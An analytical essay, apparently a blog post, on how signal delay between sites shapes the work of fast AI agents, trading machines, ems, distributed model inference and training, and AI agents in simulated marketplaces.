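The delay ratio, round-trip signal time divided by decision time, quantifies the first step. The table uses a round trip of 8 milliseconds, about the time a signal takes over a microwave link between Chicago and New Jersey and back. The third row comes from *Ultra Instinct* (2025), a blog post about AI assistants that would react ten times a second, fast enough to notice a flash of surprise on someone's face.

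| Agent | Time for one decision | Delay ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Trading machine | 1 µs | 8,000 |
| Em at 1,000 times human speed | 0.1 ms | 80 |
| Assistant that reacts ten times a second | 0.1 s | 0.08 |
| Agent that takes a second for each step | 1 s | 0.008 |

The trading machine could make 8,000 decisions in the time it waits for one reply. For the agent in the last row, the wait is less than a hundredth of the time it takes to complete one step.

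Lost decisions matter only if the machine had something to decide. Readers who commented on Henson's article pointed out that a fast mind could run many projects at once instead of sitting idle. *Subjective relativity time dilation and divergence*, a post from about 2011 on the forum LessWrong, drew a similar reply that an AI need not be impatient and can wait as long as its goals require.

These replies work when an AI system has plenty to do. If the trading machine needed a response after every decision, it could rotate through 8,001 projects without reducing its total output. But each project would take 8,001 times as long. A job that needed a million consecutive exchanges would take a second if responses were instant and more than two hours with an 8-millisecond wait. The delay therefore matters when one job is urgent and its steps depend on each other.

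An em's speed is also a choice, and running faster costs more money. Grace (2015) explains in *Time flies when robots rule the earth* that an em running twice as fast needs about twice as much computing power, so running slower is often worth it. Hanson adds in his blog post *Fast Em Bosses* that for any distance between partners, there is a speed above which they begin to notice the communication delay.

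Suppose two partners 8 milliseconds apart exchange messages after every decision, and each decision takes 1 millisecond. One step then takes 9 milliseconds. If they spend roughly a thousand times as much on computing to make each decision a thousand times faster, a step takes 8.001 milliseconds, which is 11% less.

Such partners could move closer together, or stay where they are and run more slowly. In *Variations*, a chapter of his book, Hanson suggests that typical em speeds may gradually decline as cities grow and signals take longer to cross them.

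### How often partners need to talk

The second step is the weakest, because it depends entirely on the work. If an agent makes n decisions between exchanges and then waits for a reply, the share of its time that it spends waiting is

r / (n + r)

where r is the delay ratio. For the same 8-millisecond round trip:

| Time for one decision | Reply needed after every decision | After every 1,000 | After every 1,000,000 |
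|---|---|---|---|
| 1 µs | 99.99% | 89% | 0.8% |
| 0.1 ms | 99% | 7% | 0.008% |
| 0.1 s | 7% | 0.008% | almost none |
| 1 s | 0.8% | 0.0008% | almost none |

The share of time a system loses depends on how often it has to send a message and wait for a reply. A machine that decides every microsecond and consults its partners once in a million decisions loses the same 0.8% as an agent that thinks for a second and consults them after every step, because both exchange one message a second. A faster system loses a larger share only if it also needs replies more often.

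A faster agent may well need to consult its colleagues more often. If an em runs a thousand times faster but works in the same way as before, it will have a question for a colleague a thousand times as often. Hanson has good reason to assume that ems would work in the same way, because they copy human minds and human ways of working. An AI collective could organise its work differently.

Collectives do best at tasks they can split into parts and complete in parallel, according to *Superintelligence 5*, a reading group's notes on Bostrom's chapter about forms of superintelligence. The notes add that a collective generally has more communication overhead than a single fast mind. A collective that can choose its tasks, or how to divide them, can limit that overhead.

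In *Sources of advantage for digital agents over biological agents* (Bostrom, 2014), an excerpt from his book, Bostrom himself imagines a billion copies of one program that periodically pool their memories, so that each knows whatever the others learned in the previous hour. An hour is 450,000 times as long as a signal's round trip between Chicago and New Jersey, so the copies could be on different continents, although pooling that much memory would take enormous bandwidth.

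He also expects a "copy clan", a group of nearly identical programs with one goal, to avoid the coordination problems that arise when people want different things. Its members would need to negotiate much less, but they would still have to tell each other about anything that only one of them had seen.

The parts of a single mind need to exchange signals much more often than the members of a team do, but Bostrom uses the speed of light to show how large even a single mind could be. Nerve signals travel at 120 metres a second or less, so a brain in which any two parts can exchange signals within 10 milliseconds can be only about 60 centimetres across. An electronic mind that met the same limit could be the size of a dwarf planet, so it could have parts in both Aurora and Carteret.

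The faster a mind runs, the smaller its core has to be. According to *Subjective relativity*, the core of a mind that ran a billion times faster than a person's would have to fit into the case of a desktop computer. The mind could keep a larger store of knowledge farther away, but consulting it would take longer.

When two tasks need very close coordination, Hanson suggests giving both to one faster em, so it doesn't have to wait for a colleague. The em may be less skilled at one of the tasks and loses some time switching between them, but he thinks this would often be worthwhile in management and in the design of large software systems. A collective that followed this advice would put the members that exchange the most messages inside one machine, and the remaining messages would be those that best tolerate delay.

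### Partners that stay apart

Even when delay does harm, partners may have stronger reasons to be in different places. A trading firm with servers in Aurora and Carteret runs a small collective. The servers share an owner and a purpose, and the delay ratio between them is about 8,000 if each decision takes a microsecond. The third step of the argument implies that the firm should have put them in one place long ago.

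The firm's servers stay 1,179 km apart because each has to be next to a different matching engine. The firm gives each server rules it can apply on its own, so the link between them has to carry very little data, and a server can sometimes predict that data before it arrives.

One commenter on *Subjective relativity* used trading machines to argue the opposite. The commenter said these machines decide so fast that they can't usefully communicate beyond a few kilometres, because conditions at one machine change before the news reaches another. But firms spent hundreds of millions of dollars on links that carry this kind of news from Chicago to New Jersey. The news is out of date when it arrives, but it is still valuable because nobody else in New Jersey has anything newer.

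Another reason for doubt comes from *Henson On Ems*, where Hanson replied to Henson that the distance over which people can talk without delay has rarely decided the size of a city or a culture. City size has depended more on how far people can commute in an hour, and societies held together when letters took weeks. Hanson thinks ems might well form units small enough for easy conversation, but he expects them to have important dealings over longer distances too.

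*Subjective relativity* draws a less hopeful conclusion from the same history. When messages took months, languages and customs drifted apart because groups came up with new ideas faster than they could share them. The paper estimates that minds running a million times faster than humans would face about the same delay, relative to their speed of thought, as people did before the telegraph. If so, they would split into many separate communities. This prediction applies to minds that keep developing on their own. Copies of one program would have less chance to drift apart if they pooled what they learned every hour.

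Crowding also has drawbacks. Henson's community of 28 million minds would draw about 540 gigawatts, and he put it in the deep ocean to keep it cool. Hanson expects cooling pipes to take up roughly half the volume of an em city. In *Infrastructure*, another chapter of his book, he predicts that high rents near the centre would lead owners to install denser, more expensive computers there. He also thinks the very fastest ems would often be at the edges of the city, since a mind that spends what feels like a lifetime writing one piece of software has little need to meet others.

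### When distance decides a race

Rivals are in a different position from partners, because a delay far too short to slow their work can still decide who wins. Suppose two agents react to the same news, and one of them is near enough to the exchange that its order arrives a time d earlier, other things being equal. Each agent's response time varies at random from one race to the next, following a normal distribution (a bell curve) with standard deviation s. The difference between the two response times then has a standard deviation of s√2, and the nearer agent wins with probability

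Φ(d / (s√2))

where Φ(x) is the chance that a normally distributed quantity falls less than x standard deviations above its average. A lead of 4 milliseconds, roughly the one-way time between Chicago and New Jersey, has the following effect. The last column assumes 100 races a day worth $10 each, as in the earlier examples:

| Typical variation in response time (s) | Nearer agent's chance of winning | Extra winnings from being nearer |
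|---|---|---|
| 1 µs | almost 100% | $500 a day |
| 1 ms | 99.8% | $498 a day |
| 10 ms | 61% | $111 a day |
| 100 ms | 51% | $11 a day |
| 1 s | 50.1% | $1 a day |

These figures are illustrative, and real response times often include a few very slow ones that a bell curve leaves out. But they show why a location can be very valuable to one kind of machine and almost worthless to another. The same 4 milliseconds are worth $500 a day to a trading machine and $11 a day to an agent whose response time varies by 100 milliseconds.

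The agents' average speed doesn't appear in the formula. Two agents that each took a second to decide, but whose timing never varied by more than a few microseconds, would have a delay ratio of only 0.008, yet the nearer one would still win every race. Slow AI systems competing under a first-come rule could therefore have a reason to gather near the exchange if their timing were regular enough, even though they would lose almost nothing by working with distant partners.

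### Rivals around an engine, partners around each other

Trading is therefore a poor model for a collective working on its own. Each firm in the hall at Mahwah wants to be near the matching engine and would prefer that the other firms weren't there. Adding a millisecond to every message to the engine would not change who wins, but adding a millisecond to every message within a collective would slow any work that had to wait for replies, and no member would gain from it.

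Partners can also choose where to gather, while the trading firms are tied to one exchange's building. A collective whose members needed only each other could gather anywhere with cheap land and power, and could build another hall if the first became expensive. Its members might be packed as tightly as trading servers, but nobody could charge them much for the location.

Among the earlier cases, Hyperliquid's validators are the closest to partners that move nearer each other to reduce delay, because they wait for each other's votes. But the designers chose how much waiting to require. Two thirds of the votes were enough, so the slowest few validators could be far away without holding up the rest.

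### Collectives that have rivals

Members of a collective may cooperate with each other while competing with outsiders. Hanson expects owners to pay for faster ems when a project is racing against others, and when ems negotiate or argue, because the faster side can out-think the slower one. Whether such competition also draws fast systems to one place depends on where the race ends.

A collective of AI agents competing to trade first on an exchange needs only the members that place orders to be beside the matching engine. When two collectives race to finish a design, they have no equivalent place to be near. Neither gains by moving closer to its rival, but each may gain by moving its own members closer together.

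Suppose each design takes a million steps, and each step consists of one second of thought followed by an exchange of messages. A collective whose members work in one building finishes in about 11.6 days. One whose members are 8 milliseconds apart finishes 2.2 hours later. If only the first to finish gets anything, the second collective could get nothing because of a delay that adds less than 1% to its working time.

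They will usually matter much less, because long projects rarely run to schedule. If each collective's finishing time typically varied by a day, the formula for races would give the collective in a single building a 53% chance of winning. If their times varied by only a few minutes, it would almost always win.

Much faster AI would strengthen the case for gathering in one place. *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, an online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that the laws of physics permit minds that think tens of thousands of times faster than people, and perhaps millions or billions. If the agents in the design race became a thousand times faster, each step would take a millisecond of thought. The collective in one building would finish in about 17 minutes, and the scattered one in two and a half hours.

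That comparison assumes that the design requires only thought and messages. A reader of Henson's article objected that fast minds would still have to wait for the physical world whenever they built something or ran an experiment. If each collective had to test its design in a laboratory for a month, the scattered one would start about two hours later than the other, and the laboratory's own delays could easily be longer than that.

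## How far apart AI systems can work today

The chips that run one copy of a large AI model usually have to be within metres of each other. Chips that train a model together can be 1,000 km apart, and AI agents that exchange text can be almost anywhere. The difference comes mostly from how often the machines have to wait for one another.

### One model on many chips

A language model writes text one token (a short word or a fragment of a longer one) at a time. To choose each token, it passes a long list of numbers through a stack of layers, and each layer has to finish before the next can start. The largest models don't fit in one chip's memory, so companies divide every layer among several chips, a method called tensor parallelism. Each chip calculates part of the layer's result, and the chips then add their parts together so that every chip has the full result.

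A layer usually has two stages, and the chips have to combine their results after each one. A model with 80 layers therefore needs 160 exchanges per token, according to *Echo* (2026), which proposes a way to compress these messages. Every chip is idle until the exchange is complete, according to *A Switch-Centric In-Network Architecture for Accelerating LLM Inference in Shared-Memory Network* (2026).

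The waiting slows models substantially even inside one machine. *Characterizing Parallelism Strategies in LLM Inference* (Mirzaei and Mitra, 2026) found that exchanges between chips can take up 30–40% of the time a model spends generating text. *SiFAR* (2026) measured the delay by skipping the exchanges, which ruins the text but shows how long they take. Without them, a small model, Llama-3.1-8B, ran 18% faster on two chips and 43% faster on eight.

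Mirzaei and Mitra estimate the delay that exchanges add to each token as

L × k × (P − 1) × (α + M / (Pβ))

where L is the number of layers, k the number of exchanges per layer, P the number of chips, α the fixed delay of each message, M the amount of data and β the capacity of the link. Suppose a company divided each layer of a 100-layer model between Aurora and Carteret, with a one-way delay of 4 milliseconds. If each site counts as one chip and the data itself takes no time to send, the added delay is

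100 × 2 × (2 − 1) × 4 ms = 800 ms

Each token would take 0.8 seconds longer. A model that writes 100 tokens a second, a plausible speed for a commercial service, needs only 10 milliseconds for each one. Much shorter distances would also slow it down:

| Distance between the two halves | One-way delay | Added to each token | Tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 metres of fibre | 0.5 µs | 0.1 ms | 99 |
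| 10 km of fibre | 50 µs | 10 ms | 50 |
| 100 km of fibre | 0.5 ms | 100 ms | 9 |
| Aurora to Carteret by microwave | 4 ms | 800 ms | 1.2 |

A microwave link would also be slowed by the amount of data. When a model with 70 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) serves eight users at once, each message is about 128 kilobytes, according to *Understanding and Improving Communication Performance in Multi-node LLM Inference* (2025). Jefferson's 2012 network would have taken 3.2 milliseconds to send one, so fibre would have delivered it sooner.

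Changes to the model's design can reduce the delay. *Inference economics of language models* (2025) describes a layer that runs both stages at the same time, which halves the number of sequential exchanges. In the example, that would still leave 0.4 seconds per token. *Ladder-residual* (2025) proposes a design that calculates and communicates at the same time, and calls it practically infeasible to use ordinary tensor parallelism beyond a single machine, which then usually held eight chips.

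A company that had to use both cities would do better with pipeline parallelism, putting the first 50 layers in Aurora and the last 50 in Carteret. The data for each token would cross to Carteret once, and the finished token would return to Aurora so that work on the next could start. This would add 8 milliseconds per token instead of 800, and the model would still generate about 56 tokens a second. While one site waited, it could process text for other users.

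The drawback of dividing the stack into groups of layers is that only one group works on a given token at a time. Dividing every layer lets all the chips work on the token at once, so companies accept the many exchanges this requires when the chips are close together. They can also combine the two methods, splitting each layer among the chips within a site and the stack of layers between sites.

Companies rarely have a reason to split one copy of a model between cities, because the chips it needs fit in one room. To serve more users, they can run more copies elsewhere, and the copies don't need to communicate with each other. The strongest reason to keep AI chips close together today therefore applies only within a single copy.

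### Training across several sites

Training uses far more chips than running one copy of a model, but distant sites need to communicate much less often. In the simplest method, data parallelism, each site has a complete copy of the model, processes its own share of a large batch of text, and calculates how every parameter should change to improve the model's predictions. The sites then average their results, update their copies and start on the next batch.

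In *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?*, the research group Epoch AI considered an extreme case in which 23 data centres in the eastern United States, linked by 4,800 km of fibre, would train a model with 72 trillion parameters in about 100 days. The data centres would draw 10 gigawatts, about as much as all the Nvidia AI chips in use at the end of 2024. Training would take about 1.8 million updates, or one about every five seconds.

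At each update, every site has to pass its neighbour an amount of data equal to the size of the model. With 16 bits per parameter and links that carry 6 petabits (6,000 trillion bits) per second, this takes

24 ms for the signal + (72 trillion × 16 bits) / (6 petabits per second) = 24 + 192 = 216 ms

Sending the data takes eight times as long as the signal's journey. Epoch AI calculates that the data exchanges would add at most five days to the 100-day run. Putting the whole network in one building, with links of the same capacity, would save 24 milliseconds of signal travel per update, or about 12 hours over the entire run.

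Those 12 hours would matter more if training were much faster. The updates have to happen one after another, and Epoch AI notes that larger batches bring sharply diminishing returns beyond a certain size. If future chips could do the calculations for all 1.8 million updates in a day, the same signal delay would lengthen the run by half.

*ScaleAcross Explorer* (Li, Golden and colleagues, 2026) describes training jobs that Meta has run on about 100,000 chips in several buildings since it began training Llama 4. Meta keeps tensor parallelism inside one zone of a building, where messages travel quickly, and uses data parallelism between buildings. Only 11.3% of the traffic crosses between buildings. Between buildings, 99% of messages arrive within 85 microseconds, compared with 40 microseconds inside one building.

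The best arrangement depends on how much data must cross the slow links. Li and colleagues tested two clusters of chips joined by links with a sixteenth of the normal capacity. For a conventional model, data parallelism between the clusters was 28% faster than pipeline parallelism. For a model with 128 "experts" (groups of parameters, only a few of which process each token), pipeline parallelism was 49% faster. Data parallelism requires the sites to exchange updates for all the experts, while pipeline parallelism requires them to pass on only the intermediate results.

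Delay can still slow training if the data travels in many small pieces. In one of Meta's simulations, each update travelled around a ring of 1,024 chips, so each step carried little data and waiting for the signal took up most of the time. Training slowed sharply when the delay between buildings rose to one millisecond. Pipeline parallelism between the buildings was less sensitive to the delay.

NVIDIA tested a much longer distance with Nemotron-4, a model with 340 billion parameters. It split 3,072 chips between two data centres about 1,000 km apart, and training ran at more than 96% of its speed in a single data centre. Light takes five milliseconds to travel that far through fibre, more than a hundred times as long as a message typically takes inside one of Meta's buildings. The chips exchanged data while they continued calculating, which hid most of the delay.

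Microsoft has linked its Fairwater data centres in Wisconsin and Atlanta, which are roughly 700 miles (1,100 km) apart according to GeekWire's *What is an AI superfactory?*. Microsoft's *Infinite scale* (2025) describes Fairwater as a design that can join hundreds of thousands of chips in one network. In Microsoft's *From Wisconsin to Atlanta*, a manager says the linked sites support a single training job.

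### Synchronising less often

Sites with slower connections can train for longer before they compare results. In a method from Google DeepMind called DiLoCo, short for "distributed low-communication", every site starts with the same parameters θ and trains alone for H steps. Site m then has its own parameters θₘ. The M sites average how far they have moved:

Δ = (1/M) × Σ (θ − θₘ)

The sites use Δ to update the shared model and begin another round. They exchange data once every H steps instead of at every step, which cuts the total data exchanged by a factor of H. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) reports that the original DiLoCo researchers trained for up to 500 steps at a time with only a small loss of quality.

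If a step took five seconds, 500 steps would take about 42 minutes, and a delay of 24 milliseconds in each round would be negligible. DiLoCo can tolerate several seconds of delay per synchronisation, according to *What happens when nanochat meets DiLoCo?* (2025). Slow connections are still a problem because they take so long to carry the data. INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion parameters that volunteers trained over the internet, typically trained for 38 minutes and then spent 7 minutes synchronising, enough time for light to go around the Earth thousands of times.

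A newer version spreads the exchange out over several steps. In *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*, Douillard, Rush and colleagues (2026) divided the model into 24 parts and synchronised one at each step, in the background. A central program combined whatever the sites had sent and didn't wait for any that had fallen behind. In *Decoupled DiLoCo*, a blog post about the project, Douillard (2026) reports that simulated training across eight data centres needed 0.84 gigabits per second instead of 198. His team also trained a 12-billion-parameter model in four regions of the United States over links of 2 to 5 gigabits per second, more than 20 times faster than with conventional synchronisation.

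Loose connections also help when chips fail, even if all the chips are in one place. Douillard and colleagues simulated 1.2 million chips that each failed about once a year, so one failed about every 26 seconds. Eight independent groups of chips kept doing useful work 88% of the time, compared with 58% for a conventional system that could drop failed chips and continue.

It is less clear how much the method reduces model quality. *Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?* (2026) treats the loss from combining separately trained copies as DiLoCo's central limitation. Epoch AI, drawing on earlier measurements, estimates that training across eight sites instead of one is like losing a third of the computing power, and that training across 10,000 might take six times as much computing for the same result. Douillard and colleagues found no clear loss with eight groups, but their largest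 model had 9 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading models. Benchmark scores may also be too coarse to reveal a modest loss.

So far, the largest training runs have used the shortest distances:

| Training run | Size | Connection between sites |
|---|---|---|
| Meta, since Llama 4 | about 100,000 chips | Buildings on the order of 10 km apart |
| NVIDIA's Nemotron-4 test | 3,072 chips | About 1,000 km |
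| Google's Decoupled DiLoCo test | 12 billion parameters | Four US regions |
| INTELLECT-1 | 10 billion parameters | The internet |

This pattern is largely due to money. At the end of 2025, the largest training runs over the internet had used about a thousandth as much computing power as those of the leading models, and Epoch AI thinks their organisers find it harder to gather enough chips than to connect them. Companies that can afford hundreds of thousands of chips can also afford to put them close together.

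Some kinds of training need even less coordination. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many problems and learns from the attempts that succeed. The machines that produce the attempts can use a version of the model that is two to five updates old, so they can keep working while they wait for a newer one. INTELLECT-2 combined the work of more than 800 machines this way.

### Agents that send each other text

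AI agents that work as a team mostly communicate in text, which takes about four bytes per token. To produce one token, the two halves of the 100-layer model would have to exchange about three megabytes in each direction, nearly a million times as much.

Writing a message also takes much longer than sending it. Suppose an agent writes 100 tokens a second and has to wait for the signal to reach a colleague and return after every message. The time its colleague spends writing a reply is left out, since that is work and not delay:

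| Length of message | Time to write it | Time lost between Chicago and New Jersey (12 ms round trip) | Time lost between opposite sides of the Earth (200 ms round trip) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 tokens | 0.5 s | 2% | 29% |
| 200 tokens | 2 s | 0.6% | 9% |
| 2,000 tokens | 20 s | 0.06% | 1% |
| 200 tokens, from a model 100 times as fast | 0.02 s | 38% | 91% |

These calculations assume signals travel through straight fibre, and results for working teams will differ. Agents that read files, run programs or think at length before replying would lose a smaller share of their time to signal delay. Distance would seriously slow two agents in Chicago and New Jersey only if models wrote perhaps a hundred times faster and the agents still consulted each other after every short message.

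The software that connects AI agents is not designed around microseconds. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated market, built at Microsoft, in which AI agents communicate through ordinary web requests to a central server. The researchers chose web requests because online shops and the new standards for communication between agents use them too.

### The first offer wins

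The agents in Magentic Marketplace compete with each other as well as exchange messages. Some buy for customers, and others sell for restaurants or building contractors. Each customer wants one to three items and one or two extras, such as outdoor seating. The buying agent searches for businesses, asks them questions, receives priced offers and pays for one. Its score is the value of the order to the customer minus the price, and an order that lacks anything the customer asked for has no value.

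Bansal and colleagues ran markets with up to 100 customers and 300 businesses, using models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Alibaba. The buying agents chose the first offer they received 60–100% of the time, depending on the model and the market, and hardly ever chose the third. The researchers put the advantage of responding first at 10 to 30 times, although it was 4.5 times in the mildest case, when GPT-4.1 hired contractors (60% against 13.3%). A business's position in the search results made little difference to the leading models.

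Taking the first offer isn't always a mistake. The researchers used three identical businesses to test the effect of search position, and if the offers in their test of arrival order were also equally good, an agent lost nothing by taking the first. But another experiment suggests the habit can hurt customers. When buying agents saw 100 search results instead of three, customers were worse off by 4% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 (on its lowest reasoning setting) and 65% with Claude Sonnet 4. The researchers think the agents received more poor offers early on and accepted them, though the longer list may also have confused the models.

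Bansal and colleagues warn that this bias could start an "arms race for response speed". The incentive resembles the one in trading, since a slightly faster seller could take most of the business from a slightly cheaper one. But the experiment measured the order in which offers arrived, not the time between them, so it doesn't show that sellers would gain from saving milliseconds.

At first, being closer to the marketplace probably wouldn't help selling agents much. If an agent's response time varies by a second, being a few milliseconds closer would hardly ever decide a race. The agent could gain much more by using a faster model or writing shorter messages. It could also skip the language model and send a prepared offer, since the marketplace allows simple programs to take part alongside AI agents.

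Once several sellers did that, their response times could become short and regular enough that distance from the central server would determine whose response arrived first. Every message in this market passes through that server, so sellers would have a reason to rent space beside it, as trading firms do beside a matching engine.

Buyers could stop such a race more easily than stock exchanges can. An agent that waited five seconds and then compared all the offers would give a seller no advantage for answering in one second instead of two. It would work like a batch auction, and the customer would get a better deal without persuading anyone else to change the rules. The agents' owners therefore have good reason to correct the bias, and models newer than those in the 2025 study may already behave differently. Waiting wouldn't help if buyers were competing for the last concert ticket and the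 seller gave it to whoever paid first.

### Electricity and the grid

Electricity influences where companies put the largest AI data centres more than signal delay does. Li and colleagues write that power, grid and cooling constraints determine the distances between Meta's buildings. Shilov (2026) reports in *Power and cooling limits push 100,000+ accelerator AI clusters past single data* that the same limits are pushing the largest clusters beyond single data centres, and that Google, Cisco and Marvell are developing networks to connect them across regions.

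For its hypothetical 10-gigawatt training run, Epoch AI looked for gas power plants with spare capacity. The plant with the most, in Maryland, had about 800 megawatts to spare, so the run would need 23 plants. Connecting the sites would cost about $410 million, including $290 million to lay fibre. The fibre would cost about as much as Spread's cable between Chicago and New Jersey reportedly did, but connecting the sites would add less than 1% to the $90 billion cost of building the data centres.

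Waiting for electricity delays AI training far more than sending signals between sites does. In the United States, a request to connect 200 megawatts or more to the grid takes over 55 months to process, according to Epoch AI. A company that avoided that wait by using several smaller sites would lose at most five days of a 100-day training run. Utilities may also prefer smaller customers in different places, because a utility loses less if one small customer goes bankrupt or needs less power than it promised to use.

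Companies still build the biggest single sites they can. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the record for power capacity at one site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. Epoch AI separately estimates that the record for computing capacity has doubled every seven months. A single site has fewer links that can fail, needs permits from fewer authorities and can run any training method, including future ones that might require more communication. Epoch AI expects companies to spread a training run over distant sites only when they can't get enough power in one place.

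*Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025), a study of what such training means for regulation, predicts that power shortages will make it more common. It notes that the United States has large amounts of unused optical fibre that could connect the sites. WhiteFibre, a data-centre company, already sells such a system. Lagonsin (2026), in *WhiteFibre launches cross-data-centre AI supercluster*, reports that it joins two data centres 83 km apart with 12 strands of unused fibre, and that customers can treat them as a single cluster. A customer could train a model across both buildings or run separate copies in each. But a signal takes about 0.4 milliseconds to travel between them, so a 100-layer model with every layer divided between the two would write only about 11 tokens a second.
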